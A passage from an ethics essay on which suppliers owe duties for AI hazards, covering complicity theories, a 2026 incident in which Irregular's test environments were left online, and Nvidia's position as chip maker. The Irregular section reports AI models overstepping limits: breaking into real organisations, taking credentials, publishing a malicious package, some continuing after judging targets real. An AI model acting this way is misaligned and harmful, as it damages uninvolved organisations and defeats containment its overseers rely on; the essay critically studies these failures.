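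Stanbury and colleagues apply this to fertility clinics that push expensive extras of doubtful value. A doctor who provides the extras is complicit, since the clinic relies on doctors to provide them. A doctor who knows that colleagues provide them and says nothing, but never provides them himself, is not complicit, though he also has some responsibility to act. The complicit doctor owes what Stanbury and colleagues call a moral response, such as challenging the practice, or at least declaring her own part in it and raising her concerns as best she can. This obligation comes fairly close to a duty to disclose.

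By these standards, a freezer company that knew nothing of the virus and had no reason to ask is not complicit. If it knew, and doing the research was wrong, it is slightly complicit, and more so if its staff helped to plan the work. But the research may not be wrong, since breeding the virus could be justifiable with good precautions, as could training a frontier model. The laboratory would still have a creator's duty, as Mel did after blamelessly lending his car, but there would be no wrong for anyone to be complicit in. The idea of complicity is more useful if the laboratory learns that the virus is deadly and hides the fact, and the company knows this but keeps servicing the freezers.

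Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland distinguish between initiating, enabling and allowing harm, and the distinction doesn't depend on anyone having done wrong. If a cart runs downhill into a man, the person who pushed it initiated the harm. Someone who took away a rock that would have stopped the cart enabled the harm, and someone who only watched allowed it. As Woollard explains in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (2019), they examined an argument that rich people must do something about global poverty because they contributed to it, so they needed to know what counts as contributing. They concluded that enabling does. In their view, a rich country that sells arms to a dictator contributes to the terror that follows, and knowingly giving others the means of doing harm is a particularly bad way to contribute.

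On this view, the freezer company is an enabler, so it is more than a bystander. But it is not much like the arms dealer, because an arms dealer knows what weapons are for.

### Duties without blame

The political philosopher David Miller separates the question of who produced a bad situation from that of who should put it right. He thinks various connections to the situation can give someone the duty to put it right, including having caused it, having benefited from it and being able to remedy it. When these connections point to different people, one has to weigh them. All three apply only weakly to the freezer company, which supplied some equipment, made a modest profit and can't do much about a virus.

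Iris Marion Young went further, arguing in her work on sweatshops that everybody whose actions help to sustain an injustice shares a responsibility to change it, to an extent that depends on their position and power. That includes governments, manufacturers, shoppers and even the exploited workers. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) applies Young's model to AI and compares data labelers with sweatshop workers. It combines the model with Karl-Otto Apel's view that we are all jointly responsible for discovering problems, discussing them and making sure somebody is assigned to solve them.

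Apel's point is useful because a hazard may go unnoticed when everybody assumes that somebody else is looking for it. But neither view can identify a hazard's creators. If everyone connected with the flu research shares responsibility for it, then the freezer company does, and perhaps the neighbours do too. The duty that the laboratory owes the neighbours must be different from any duty they share with it. This is not really an objection to Young, who meant her model to supplement individual liability and was concerned with unjust social structures.

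Kiener (2024) gives a narrower account in *AI and Responsibility*. He argues that a person must answer for a harm, even if she was not at fault, when she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. A careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck still owes the parents an explanation, and it would be callous of him to tell them that the death had nothing to do with him. A small contribution is enough, although someone who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer. Kiener concludes that when AI causes harm, usually too many people are answerable rather than too few. Society can't hold them all to account in practice, and he thinks that picking a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

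In one of Kiener's examples, a self-driving car speeds up in fog because of software that Carol designed. It then skids because Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, and Kiener holds that both Carol and Dan must answer for the crash. He doesn't discuss the company that made the tyres. On his account, it must answer only if it had an obligation to guard against such crashes. He assumes, without much argument, that everyone involved in developing and using AI has such an obligation, but whether a freezer company or a chip maker has one is disputed.

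Kiener's subject is also what people owe after a harm, whereas a creator's duty can begin before any harm occurs. But he seems right that contributing is not enough by itself, and that there must also be some reason why this contributor, rather than anybody else, should have been looking out for the danger.

### "Someone else would have supplied it"

Many suppliers would prefer the simpler defence that the laboratory could have bought its freezers elsewhere. This is often true. If the company had refused to sell, the laboratory would have gone to a rival, and the neighbours would have been in the same danger. Anyone who believes that people are accountable only for the difference they make will conclude that the company is not accountable.

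Many philosophers reject that belief. Kutz holds participants accountable for what they do together, regardless of how much difference each of them made. *An ethical defense of safer supply*, which considers whether services for drug users are complicit in drug use, discusses a case in which Red sells Pat a gun and Pat uses it to murder Zed. Red is complicit because Red supplied the weapon, even though Pat could have bought a gun from someone else or used a kitchen knife. Kiener similarly does not excuse the actual cause of a harm, though he does excuse a backup that would otherwise have caused it.

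*Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019) examines a different reason, offered by Barry and Øverland. One person's greenhouse gas emissions make no apparent difference to the climate, but Barry and Øverland think that person still has a moral reason to avoid emitting, because the emissions may be among the conditions that actually bring about the harm. A supplier whose goods are in the laboratory has less reason to doubt that its contribution is among such conditions.

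The excuse is also irrelevant to a creator's duty, which concerns what the company should do after the sale, not whether it should have refused it. If the rival had sold the freezers instead, we would ask what the rival owed. But the company sold them, and the rival is not going to investigate the virus or warn the neighbours on a competitor's behalf.

Replaceability matters more for its effect on a supplier's bargaining power. A company that makes the only suitable freezers can refuse to deliver them until it has seen the laboratory's safety studies. If ten other companies make them, the laboratory will probably buy from one of those instead. So it is reasonable to expect more of an irreplaceable supplier, because it can find out more and insist on more.

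### Five questions for each contributor

These accounts disagree about a good deal, but together they suggest five questions to ask about any contributor to a frontier model:

1. How replaceable was its input?
2. Was the input general, or tailored to this model?
3. What did the contributor know about the hazard, or what could it have found out?
4. Could it change or stop the hazard?
5. Did it share the project's aim or profits?

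Whether a contribution was tailored to the hazard probably matters most, because it best shows whether the contributor helped make the hazard or only made something that others used to make it. An ordinary freezer can store flu virus, for example, but it isn't designed for that purpose. A company that tailors its product also tends to learn what the product is for, since it would be hard to design storage for a virus without asking about the virus. Exercises written to teach a frontier model to break into computer networks would be tailored in this sense, but the electricity used to train it would not.

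Someone who merely knows about a hazard has only a knower's duty. Suppose a salesman from a rival company hears about the virus at a conference. He may know as much as the freezer company does, but he only has to tell someone, like the passer-by who overheard the remark about Mel's brakes. A duty to investigate is a duty to find out what one doesn't yet know, so what one already knows can't fully explain why one has that duty.

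The salesman does not seem to become a creator by staying silent, even for a long time. His silence may count as a contribution, since according to *Responding to Global Poverty*, a review of Barry and Øverland's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, someone who fails in a duty to assist starts contributing to the harm himself, and contributes more with each further failure. But the salesman can end that contribution by speaking.

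Knowledge matters more when it comes before a contribution. If the company delivers another ten freezers after learning about the virus, it has chosen to help with the virus, which it had not done before. An ordinary seller only has to make enquiries if it has some reason to be suspicious, but it should gain nothing by deliberately not asking.

Power over a hazard doesn't make someone its creator. A health inspector who could close the laboratory is not a creator of the virus bred there. But power does affect what a contributor can do about the hazard, and one with no access to the laboratory can do little more than ask questions. What a contributor can do also depends on timing. A company that sold the laboratory its freezers outright five years ago can do little now, but if its technicians still keep them running, it is contributing every week and could stop.

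A contributor that shares the project's aim cannot easily claim that the project was somebody else's. The criminal courts take a similar view of intention, and *Novus Actus and Beyond* cites the adage that "intended consequences are never too remote". Sharing the profits is weaker evidence that the project was also the contributor's. A seller who receives a percentage has more reason than one who receives a fixed price to want the research to succeed, and perhaps to keep quiet about its dangers. It seems fair to ask those who gain from a risk to help pay for investigating it, but owning a tiny part of the laboratory through a pension fund does not make someone a creator of the virus.

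No single answer is enough to establish a creator's duty. The case for one is strongest when a contributor supplied something tailored to the project, knew or could have found out what it was helping to make, and can still examine or change the result. Suppose the freezer company designed the storage for this virus, and its technicians visit every week and keep the temperature records that would show whether any samples had thawed. The company would then seem to owe the neighbours more than the salesman did. The case would be stronger still if it shared in the profits or was the only possible supplier. A company that delivered six standard freezers to a laboratory it had no reason to question would owe no such duty, however badly the laboratory needed them.

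The duty may also cover only part of a hazard. The company that designed the storage should investigate whether the virus could escape from it, and tell the neighbours if it could. It is not able to study how the virus spreads between people. If its technicians happened to learn something about that, they would have the same duty to pass it on as anyone else.

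## Testing contractors: Irregular and the 2026 test breaches

A testing contractor resembles a company that designs storage for a dangerous virus, because its equipment has to contain what its clients make. Irregular, an Israeli startup, measures the hacking ability of new AI models before their developers release them. In 2026 it mistakenly left test environments connected to the internet, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used the connection to enter the systems of real organisations.

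### From April to November

The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which Irregular builds a simulated network with a fictional company on it and the model has to break in and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest breaches to April. Anthropic had told its model, Claude, that there was no internet access, and Claude took most of what it found online to be part of the exercise.

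In one scenario, the fictional company happened to share its name with a real website. Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target, so it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran the package in the hour or so before the registry removed it. In a third, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

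Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it found in public repositories in the other two, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article.

Nobody seems to have noticed these incidents for months. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face in a separate incident, and two days later Anthropic started to search its own test records. It reviewed 141,006 runs and had found all three incidents by 24 July. On 27 July it notified Irregular and two of the three organisations, neither of which had detected anything. It had not yet managed to reach the third.

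Anthropic almost certainly alerted Irregular to the problem, and Irregular then alerted the other developers, though press reports differ on the sequence. Anthropic's report gives a date for each step, and it is consistent with Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which says Irregular contained the problem after working on it with a customer. Irregular informed OpenAI on 29 July (OpenAI, 2026). Globes reported that Meta also learned of its case from Irregular, and Asianet Newsable's summary says Irregular informed Google at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, says Irregular informed all four developers in late July. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports Google's claim that it detected its own incidents that month. Google may have found something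 independently, but that would not change who alerted Irregular.

The public found out more slowly. Anthropic published its report on 30 July and OpenAI followed on 4 August. Meta confirmed a breach the same week in a short statement and promised a full account later. On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that he had asked Irregular whether other clients were affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that they could not give further details. Irregular published its own post later in August. Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal contacted it in September, and it confirmed its three breaches on 18 September.

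On 3 November Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a conference in London that human error and time pressure were to blame. Bloomberg quoted him as saying the fix was "very straightforward" and that the company had solved the problem "during the same day where everything happened". He presumably meant the day Irregular learned of the problem, because models had been getting onto the internet since April.

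### The open connection and the models' conduct

The hazards in earlier examples were properties of a model. Irregular's open connection was a fault in a model's surroundings, but it endangered outsiders in much the same way, so it makes sense to ask who created it. The five questions about contributors have different answers for the connection than for how the models behaved once they were online.

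Irregular's contribution to the open connection was highly tailored. Its engineers designed the scenarios to test how well frontier models hack, chose the fictional company's name and configured the network. Irregular was also hard to replace. Globes, citing CNBC, counts it among the few bodies in the world that can do advanced tests of this kind. Lahav's description of the fix implies that Irregular could have closed the connection at any time. Its clients hired it for the work, and it shared their aim of finding dangers before release. A good aim does not remove the duty, though, since Mel had the duty even though he lent Fielding the car as a favour.

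Anthropic agrees that neither company was aware of the open connection until July, but it is less clear whether Irregular could have found out sooner. In its post, Irregular argued that the breaches were hard to detect because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks anyway.

This is a fair explanation of why nobody noticed a model attacking the wrong target, but a poor one of why nobody noticed that a supposedly sealed network was open. Irregular could have checked the network before any model ran. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on the first day it looked for them. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec put the point more bluntly in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, saying that this is "essentially the job they're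 supposed to be performing". Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests, which makes the mistake easier to understand, but a contractor that accepts such deadlines can hardly offer them as an excuse to the outsiders it endangers.

On these answers, Irregular owed a creator's duty for the open connection, and Anthropic shared that duty. Anthropic attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies and concedes that either could have prevented the breaches by checking the network or reading the logs. Anthropic had also switched off safeguards that it says would have blocked the attacks, so that it could measure what the models could do. Measuring this was sensible, but switching off the safeguards made a secure test environment more important, and Anthropic relied on Irregular's without checking it properly.

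The training firms were mostly responsible for the models' conduct, because they had trained the models and only they could retrain them. The incidents give some evidence that the conduct did not depend on the connection alone. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three Anthropic models involved, concluded in all four of its runs that the system it was attacking was real, and it continued. Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, then concluded that it was not, partly because it took a date of 2026 as proof that the environment was staged. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its cases.

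An open connection does not explain why some models stopped and another kept going. Anthropic rightly warns against reading much into its three cases, which were not a controlled experiment. Both the models and the scenarios differed, so the research model may have had clearer evidence that its target was real.

Irregular seems to have supplied neither the models' skill nor their willingness to continue. However, its co-founder Omer Nevo said in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) that the company also helps train models to make them safer. If its exercises had shaped the models that broke out, it would be partly a creator of their conduct, but there is no public evidence that they did. Otherwise it had only a knower's duty regarding that conduct, though it was unusually well informed, with logs from tests it had designed to reveal the models' behaviour.

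Both sides had reasons to talk about the connection rather than the models' conduct. Blaming a misconfiguration allows a developer to imply that little is wrong with its model, and a contractor to imply that changing the settings ended the problem. Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make the model behave as its developers intend. In August, The Indian Express reported Lahav's view that the models made matters worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways, but in November he said that a configuration issue was at fault. His earlier view seems closer to the truth, because the connection alone would not have harmed anyone.

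### What Irregular and its clients owed, and to whom

The breached organisations had the strongest claim to be told. They had not agreed to take part, some had lost credentials, and at least two did not know anything had happened. They needed to hear quickly from someone who could tell them exactly what the model had done.

Each developer could do that for its own model, and Anthropic contacted the organisations three days after identifying the incidents. Google says it made sure all three companies in its case knew and notified the federal authorities. Irregular wrote in August that it had ensured the affected parties were notified. The Record reported that Irregular had not addressed this, which seems to be a mistake. Anthropic also told the registry about the booby-trapped package. Its report mentions telling only one owner of a system that ran the package, the security company that was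 breached, but Anthropic may have had no way to identify the others.

Irregular owed these organisations a warning that covered all its customers' tests, which no developer could give because only Irregular could see them all. It said in its post that several customers' tests had involved the fictional company with the real domain, and that different models had attacked the domain. If Anthropic alone had contacted the website's owner, the owner could have repaired the damage done by Claude without knowing to look for another developer's model. A warning from one developer therefore did not discharge Irregular's duty, whereas in Mel's case somebody else's telephone call would have discharged the passer-by's.

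Irregular's other clients also depended on it, because they were sending powerful models, sometimes with safeguards removed, into an environment they wrongly believed was sealed. Once Anthropic raised the alarm, Irregular told OpenAI within two days. Its more serious failure came earlier, between April and July, when it had a duty to check its own network and didn't. A rule requiring contractors to disclose only what they know would not cover that failure.

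The public's claim is weaker than the other two, because most people could not have acted on the information in July. But people need to know what models do when a test goes wrong to decide how far to trust them, and governments need to know it to decide how to regulate them. The training firms therefore owed the public an account. Anthropic gave a detailed one that included the unflattering behaviour of Opus 4.7, while Meta disclosed very little and Google disclosed nothing until a newspaper asked.

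Google defended its silence by saying that Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time after recognising that the target was real. The company compared the incidents to a "bug bounty", in which security researchers look for weaknesses and report them to the organisations affected. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Auch Google-KI Gemini ist aus Testsystemen ausgebrochen* reports that an expert consulted by the Wall Street Journal thought Google should have informed the public.

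The expert was right, because a company running a bug bounty invites the researchers, and nobody had invited Gemini. It is also risky to rely on the absence of harm, because hazards should be disclosed before they cause any. If Gemini did stop, that is good news and a reason for Google to publish the records so that others can check. But Gemini stopped only after it had got in. Google has said only that the version involved was not the newest, so outsiders cannot tell whether they use it.

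Nobody had a duty to tell the public which organisations were breached. Naming a website with weak security could invite more attacks, and its owners had already suffered one because of somebody else's test.

### Client confidentiality as a reason for silence

Irregular maintains that all the disclosures concern one issue, which came from a single evaluation scenario, and that it fixed the problem before anyone announced it. This defense is at least partly right, because counting the announcements as four separate containment failures would be misleading. Constantin points out that four developers independently losing control of four models would be evidence of what models can do, while one faulty test environment points to a problem with managing suppliers.

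Irregular's critics object to counting several break-ins as one. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record. He also complained that an outside reader could not check anything in Irregular's post. Irregular's claim that there was a single scenario is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report, which describes a different fictional scenario for each of its three incidents. Irregular examined only the one with the real domain name in detail.

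The critics' main complaint is that Irregular published no total. It said that fewer than one in 10,000 simulations involved an incident, but not how many simulations it had run. The developers' announcements don't give a reliable total either. Anthropic and Google each reported three breached organisations, and OpenAI and Meta one each, which makes eight. But the number of organisations could be lower, because models from several developers attacked the same domain, or higher, if some incidents haven't been announced.

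A tester can publish such figures. In late July, models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond their permitted limits during tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. By 4 August, OpenAI had reported that the institute had identified 19 such events, two involving an OpenAI model. The institute named the models, said when it had detected the events and committed to an independent review.

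Irregular is in a different position, because the developers are its customers. It said it had timed its post to follow their public comments "out of respect for their respective processes". This reason has some merit, because developers show contractors unreleased models and might stop if a contractor disclosed embarrassing incidents before they did. With fewer outside tests, more hazards would probably go undiscovered. There was also a case for waiting until the breached organisations had changed their passwords.

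These reasons justify some silence, but mainly about a client's model. It was Anthropic's place to explain how Opus 4.7 behaved, and Irregular was right to let it do so first. But the open connection was Irregular's own fault, and a company can't treat its own fault as confidential just because it happened during a client's test. Discretion also didn't stop Irregular from warning other clients, since it told OpenAI that there had been related incidents at other developers.

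Waiting for every client also gives each of them a veto over disclosure. Google had known since the end of July but planned no announcement, so a contractor that always let its clients speak first might have waited indefinitely. Irregular didn't wait for Google, but it wrote in August that its post followed comments "from all relevant customers", when Google had made none. Elsewhere in the same post it referred more cautiously to "some of the relevant parties". Anybody who believed the first statement would have concluded that only three developers were involved. Confidentiality was a defensible reason for declining to answer Martin's question on 7 August, but it doesn't permit a contractor to mislead people about how many clients it has put at risk, as the first statement did.

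The developers do not appear to have minded the incidents. Nevo told Globes that Irregular had lost no clients over them and that its relationships with clients had grown stronger. This may be simply because the developers value its scarce expertise. But a contractor paid only by its clients has little commercial reason to tell outsiders more than those clients want told, and its duty to outsiders matters most when the clients want it to say nothing.

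Irregular could have told the public more without breaking Google's confidence. It could have said how many organisations the models had entered and on which dates the connection had been open, which would not have identified anyone. Saying in August that four clients were affected, however, might well have revealed Google's involvement, since only a few companies develop frontier models and Globes had already linked Irregular's work to Google's AI laboratory.

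## Chip makers: Nvidia

Nvidia's work is much less directly connected than Irregular's to what any particular model does, because customers can use Nvidia's processors for almost any large calculation, whereas Irregular designed its tests around its clients' models. But nobody can train a frontier model without processors of this kind, and according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*, Nvidia has most of the market for AI hardware.

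In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with Nvidia's chief executive, the podcaster Patel described how other companies make Nvidia's chips. Nvidia sends a design file to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes the processors and packages them with memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Another firm in Taiwan then assembles the racks. Huang replied that Nvidia tries to do "as much as necessary and as little as possible" and leaves the rest to partners.

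### Rival chips and what a sale reveals

A frontier model does not have to depend on Nvidia. Anthropic trains and runs its models mainly on Amazon's and Google's chips, according to thezvi's blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. Huang blames himself for this. He had assumed that Anthropic could raise the money it needed from ordinary venture capitalists, so Google and Amazon invested first. By the time Nvidia was willing to invest, Anthropic had done a lot of work to adapt to their chips.

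A firm that relies on Nvidia would have to do similar work to leave. Huang argues that Google's chips are less flexible and lack CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Thezvi, who owns Nvidia shares and so has no obvious reason to favor its rivals, doubts that this matters for a large part of the business. Supply is another obstacle, since Patel said Nvidia controlled the scarce manufacturing capacity for advanced chips. If Nvidia refused to sell to a training firm, the refusal would therefore probably delay the firm's next model rather than prevent it. Even a delay would hurt the firm, which gives Nvidia some power to ask questions before it delivers.

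Nvidia can tell from an order roughly how much computing power a customer will have. 董's *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, a Chinese-language account of another interview, reports Huang's estimate that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to build, and an order on that scale is hard for a seller to overlook. But Nvidia can't tell from the order what the customer will train, or whether it will train anything, because the same processors can also run an existing model for its users. If the buyer is a cloud company, Nvidia also can't tell from the order who will use the processors.

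Engineers who help keep the machines running could learn more, such as how large a training run is and how long it lasts, but they wouldn't learn what the model can do. A processor performs much the same arithmetic whether a model is learning chemistry or how to break into networks, and the difference appears only when somebody tests the model.

### The component-parts doctrine

American law has a rule for suppliers in roughly this position. Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* makes the seller of a component liable for harm from the finished product in only two situations. In the first, the component was defective and the defect caused the harm. In the second, the seller substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. California courts apply the same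 rule, according to Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, a note on jury instructions.

The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), a case about an accident at a microwave-oven factory. Komatsu supplied six presses for an automated line, and another company, Orii, drew up the layout to the factory owner's specifications. Each press had a "light curtain" that stopped the line if anything broke an infrared beam, but the layout put a robot in the path of the last press's beam, so the line could run only with that curtain off. Davis was reaching into that press to remove scrap when a colleague restarted the line, and Davis lost three fingers and half his thumb. A Komatsu technician had installed the presses, but a federal trial court ruled for Komatsu, partly because the presses themselves were not defective.

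Under the official comments on section 5, which the Tennessee court quoted, a seller participates substantially if, for example, the buyer invites it to design a component specifically for the finished product, or if it plays a large part in choosing the component that best suits the product. Building a component to the buyer's specifications is not enough, nor is giving technical advice about it.

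Nvidia's ordinary sales seem well within this protection. A model's ability to break into hospital networks is not a defect in the chips, and sending engineers to keep processors running is a technical service. The fact that training requires chips also makes little difference. In a lawsuit over deaths involving a generator, later appealed to the federal Fifth Circuit, the trial court held that Fuji owed the victims no duty because it had made only the engine, although a generator is useless without one.

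Calling a chip a component may overstate Nvidia's connection to the model. Komatsu's presses were components of the press line, not of the microwave ovens. During training, a chip is likewise a machine for making the model. It becomes part of a working product only when the finished model runs on it.

The reason behind the doctrine applies less well to Nvidia. The drafters thought it unjust and inefficient to make a supplier scrutinise another company's product, because the supplier would have to acquire expertise that the other company, which is already responsible for the product, has. A maker of presses, for example, would need to hire people who design production lines. Nvidia already employs people who build AI models, so it has much of the expertise, though not access to its customers' models. Section 5 also covers only who pays after an injury, not whether a supplier ought to have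 looked for the danger beforehand.

### The three conditions in *DeVries*

A supplier ordinarily has to warn only about the risks of its own product, as Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn* explains. The U.S. Supreme Court made an exception in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). Five manufacturers had sold pumps, turbines and other equipment for Navy ships, often without the asbestos the equipment needed to work as intended, which the Navy added later. Two veterans who had worked on the ships developed cancer and died. Their families sued the equipment makers because the asbestos companies had gone bankrupt and the Navy was apparently immune.

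By six votes to three, the justices held that a manufacturer must warn users if its product requires another part to be added, the manufacturer knows or has reason to know that the combined product is likely to be dangerous for its intended uses, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise this. They rejected a broader rule that would have required a warning whenever the manufacturer could foresee the combination, and a narrower one under which a manufacturer that sold equipment without asbestos would never have had to warn about asbestos added by others. They confined the ruling to maritime law, partly because courts have long shown special concern for sailors, so it would not bind a court in an ordinary case about chips.

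A chip sold for frontier training fails the first condition because, although it needs software to be useful, that software doesn't have to be a frontier model, let alone a dangerous one. In a conversation translated into Chinese in *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), Huang listed models for chemistry, biology, physics, robots and self-driving cars. Even if a customer who orders enough processors for a frontier training run can hardly have another purpose, that only makes a frontier model foreseeable, and the Supreme Court held that foreseeability is not enough.

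The second condition is harder to judge. Huang has spoken at length about the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, so Nvidia knows that frontier models can cause damage. But when Nvidia sells the chips, the customer's next model does not yet exist. Unlike asbestos, which was a familiar material with known dangers, that model may or may not turn out to be dangerous. Past escapes from tests give Nvidia reason to think that another model might escape, but this seems weaker than reason to think that the next one is likely to be dangerous in normal use. Nvidia would have stronger reason to think so if such incidents became common.

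Whether Nvidia meets the third condition depends on who counts as a user. Its direct customers know the danger at least as well as Nvidia does, and some of their chief executives have publicly warned about it. The staff of a hospital that a model attacks may know much less, but they use neither the chip nor the model. The sailors had not bought the turbines either, but they worked beside them and could have worn masks if warned. Hospital staff could probably do little with a general warning from a chip designer.

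The Supreme Court put the duty to warn on the equipment makers partly because they knew what the finished equipment would be like. A parts maker may know only that its part could go into any number of products, which is closer to Nvidia's position. The justices did not rule out that a parts maker might sometimes have to warn. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, thought the duty was too demanding for suppliers even when limited by the three conditions. He argued that sharing the duty weakens the incentive of whoever makes the dangerous product, and he asked whether sellers of hot dog buns would have to warn about processed meat.

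### Systems, models, finance and Hugging Face

Nvidia no longer sells only components, though. According to Tom's Hardware, it moved from chips to servers and then to platforms that fill racks and whole data centres. Helping a training firm choose and arrange such a platform could well amount to substantial participation in the design of a data centre, which would matter for hazards of the data centre itself, such as fire. To participate in the design of a model, however, Nvidia's engineers would have to help decide how the model learns or what it learns from.

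Nvidia does make those decisions for its own models. It has released more than 500 models and more than 250 datasets, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Cen and colleagues name it both as a chip designer and as one of the 36 model providers they started their search with. If one of Nvidia's own models has a hazard, Nvidia owes a creator's duty, as any training firm would, but it does not follow that it owes one for a model that OpenAI trains on its chips.

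Joint projects fall somewhere in between. Nvidia has formed the Nemotron Coalition with Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab, Perplexity and other companies, and has said it will share data, expertise and computing power with them, according to the Greek news report *Nvidia* (reporter.gr). If a member built a dangerous model from Nvidia's data, Nvidia would bear more responsibility than a seller of processors, and it could at least examine the data.

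Reporter.gr also describes Nvidia's plan, announced in August 2026, to guarantee part of the financing for data-centre projects worth up to $500 billion. Soon afterwards, Nvidia agreed to support a large OpenAI data centre in Ohio. As a guarantor, Nvidia can ask its customers questions that it couldn't easily ask as a seller. But it also stands to lose money if they fail, which gives it a reason not to publicise their problems.

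On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. Some reports, including TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026), treated the purchase as complete, but Lilly (2026), in *It's Official*, pointed out that the deal still needed regulatory approval. Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia a year earlier. Huang promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's hardware. He also offered Nvidia's help with the platform's safety and model evaluation.

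Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models. Its owner could test the most popular ones and remove any that proved dangerous, whereas a chip designer can do neither with a customer's model. Owning the platform would not make Nvidia the creator of everything on it, but distributing a model helps expose people to it, so Nvidia would have more reason to look for hazards there than it has as a seller of chips. Buying Hugging Face would not help Nvidia test or remove the closed models that training firms keep on their own or rented servers.

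### Huang on risk and responsibility

Huang has fairly consistently placed responsibility for AI risk on the companies that release the products. Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’* quotes him as saying that companies unsure of a product's safety should not release it, and that no new laws were needed. He also said that a company that felt it was losing control should pause, fix the problem and then continue.

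In September Huang told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending by 2030 (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He called predictions of catastrophe irresponsible, though he accepted that concerns about safety were legitimate. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) contrasts this with his advice a few weeks earlier that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two statements are compatible, since a lab can lose control of a model without the world ending. But a probability of zero is hard to defend, because no experiment has shown that there is no risk. Huang's estimate is therefore open to the same objection he makes to the warnings, that they are not grounded in science.

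Huang went further in an interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*, released on 23 September. He said that a lab that truly could not contain its experiments would have to shut down, and he mentioned civil and criminal liability. CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast* reports that he also said testing was the labs' responsibility and that they should get no relief from antitrust or product liability law. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that he supported auditors. 董 reports that Huang said Nvidia spends 80% of its research and development resources on verification, meaning checks that its designs work, and that AI labs spend about 80% of theirs on making models more capable. Six days later he signed the White House's voluntary accord on frontier AI, which the *Hindustan Times* describes as addressed to companies that develop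 and deploy frontier models.

Huang describes AI as a cake with five layers: energy, chips, data centres, models and applications. This picture easily leads to the view that the companies in each layer should be responsible for their own products. The product liability law he wants courts to apply has much the same effect, because section 5 shields a chip seller from liability but leaves the maker of the finished product exposed to it. His position benefits Nvidia, but it could still be correct.

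董 reports him as saying that Nvidia would never give its computing power to a system whose evaluation left humans out, which does not fit well with the rest of this account. This is a paraphrase, and he may have been thinking only of Nvidia's own computers. If he meant customers' systems too, Nvidia would have to find out how its customers evaluate their models, which is the kind of scrutiny that section 5 does not require of a supplier.

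### Whether Nvidia owes a creator's duty

The best argument that Nvidia counts as a creator of these hazards is that it keeps selling chips to the industry even though firms that train AI have admitted that their models broke into other companies' systems. It is like a freezer company that keeps delivering after learning about the virus. Nvidia makes a great deal of money from these sales and helps to finance some of the data centres that use its chips. Its staff could understand a safety report, and a customer that urgently needs chips would probably provide one if Nvidia insisted.

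However, the chips are about as general as an input can be. Nothing in their design makes a model better at hacking than at chemistry. An investigation by Nvidia also might not discover much, because it would need the training firm's permission to examine the model. Nvidia now makes models itself, which gives it the expertise to investigate but also gives training firms good reason to refuse, since they would be showing unreleased work to a competitor.

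For ordinary chip sales, the case against counting Nvidia as a creator seems stronger. Continuing to sell makes Nvidia a more knowing enabler, and might oblige it to stop supplying a customer that behaved recklessly. But selling chips doesn't let Nvidia shape or examine a particular hazard. It therefore has a knower's duty for its customers' models. If its engineers learned that a training firm was hiding a model's escape, for example, Nvidia ought to disclose it.

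Nvidia owes a creator's duty for its own models, for any hazards its data brings to a joint project, and for hazards in its chips. If a flaw in one of its processors let intruders copy the model running on it, Nvidia would have to investigate and warn its customers, regardless of who had trained the model.

### What a chip maker could disclose

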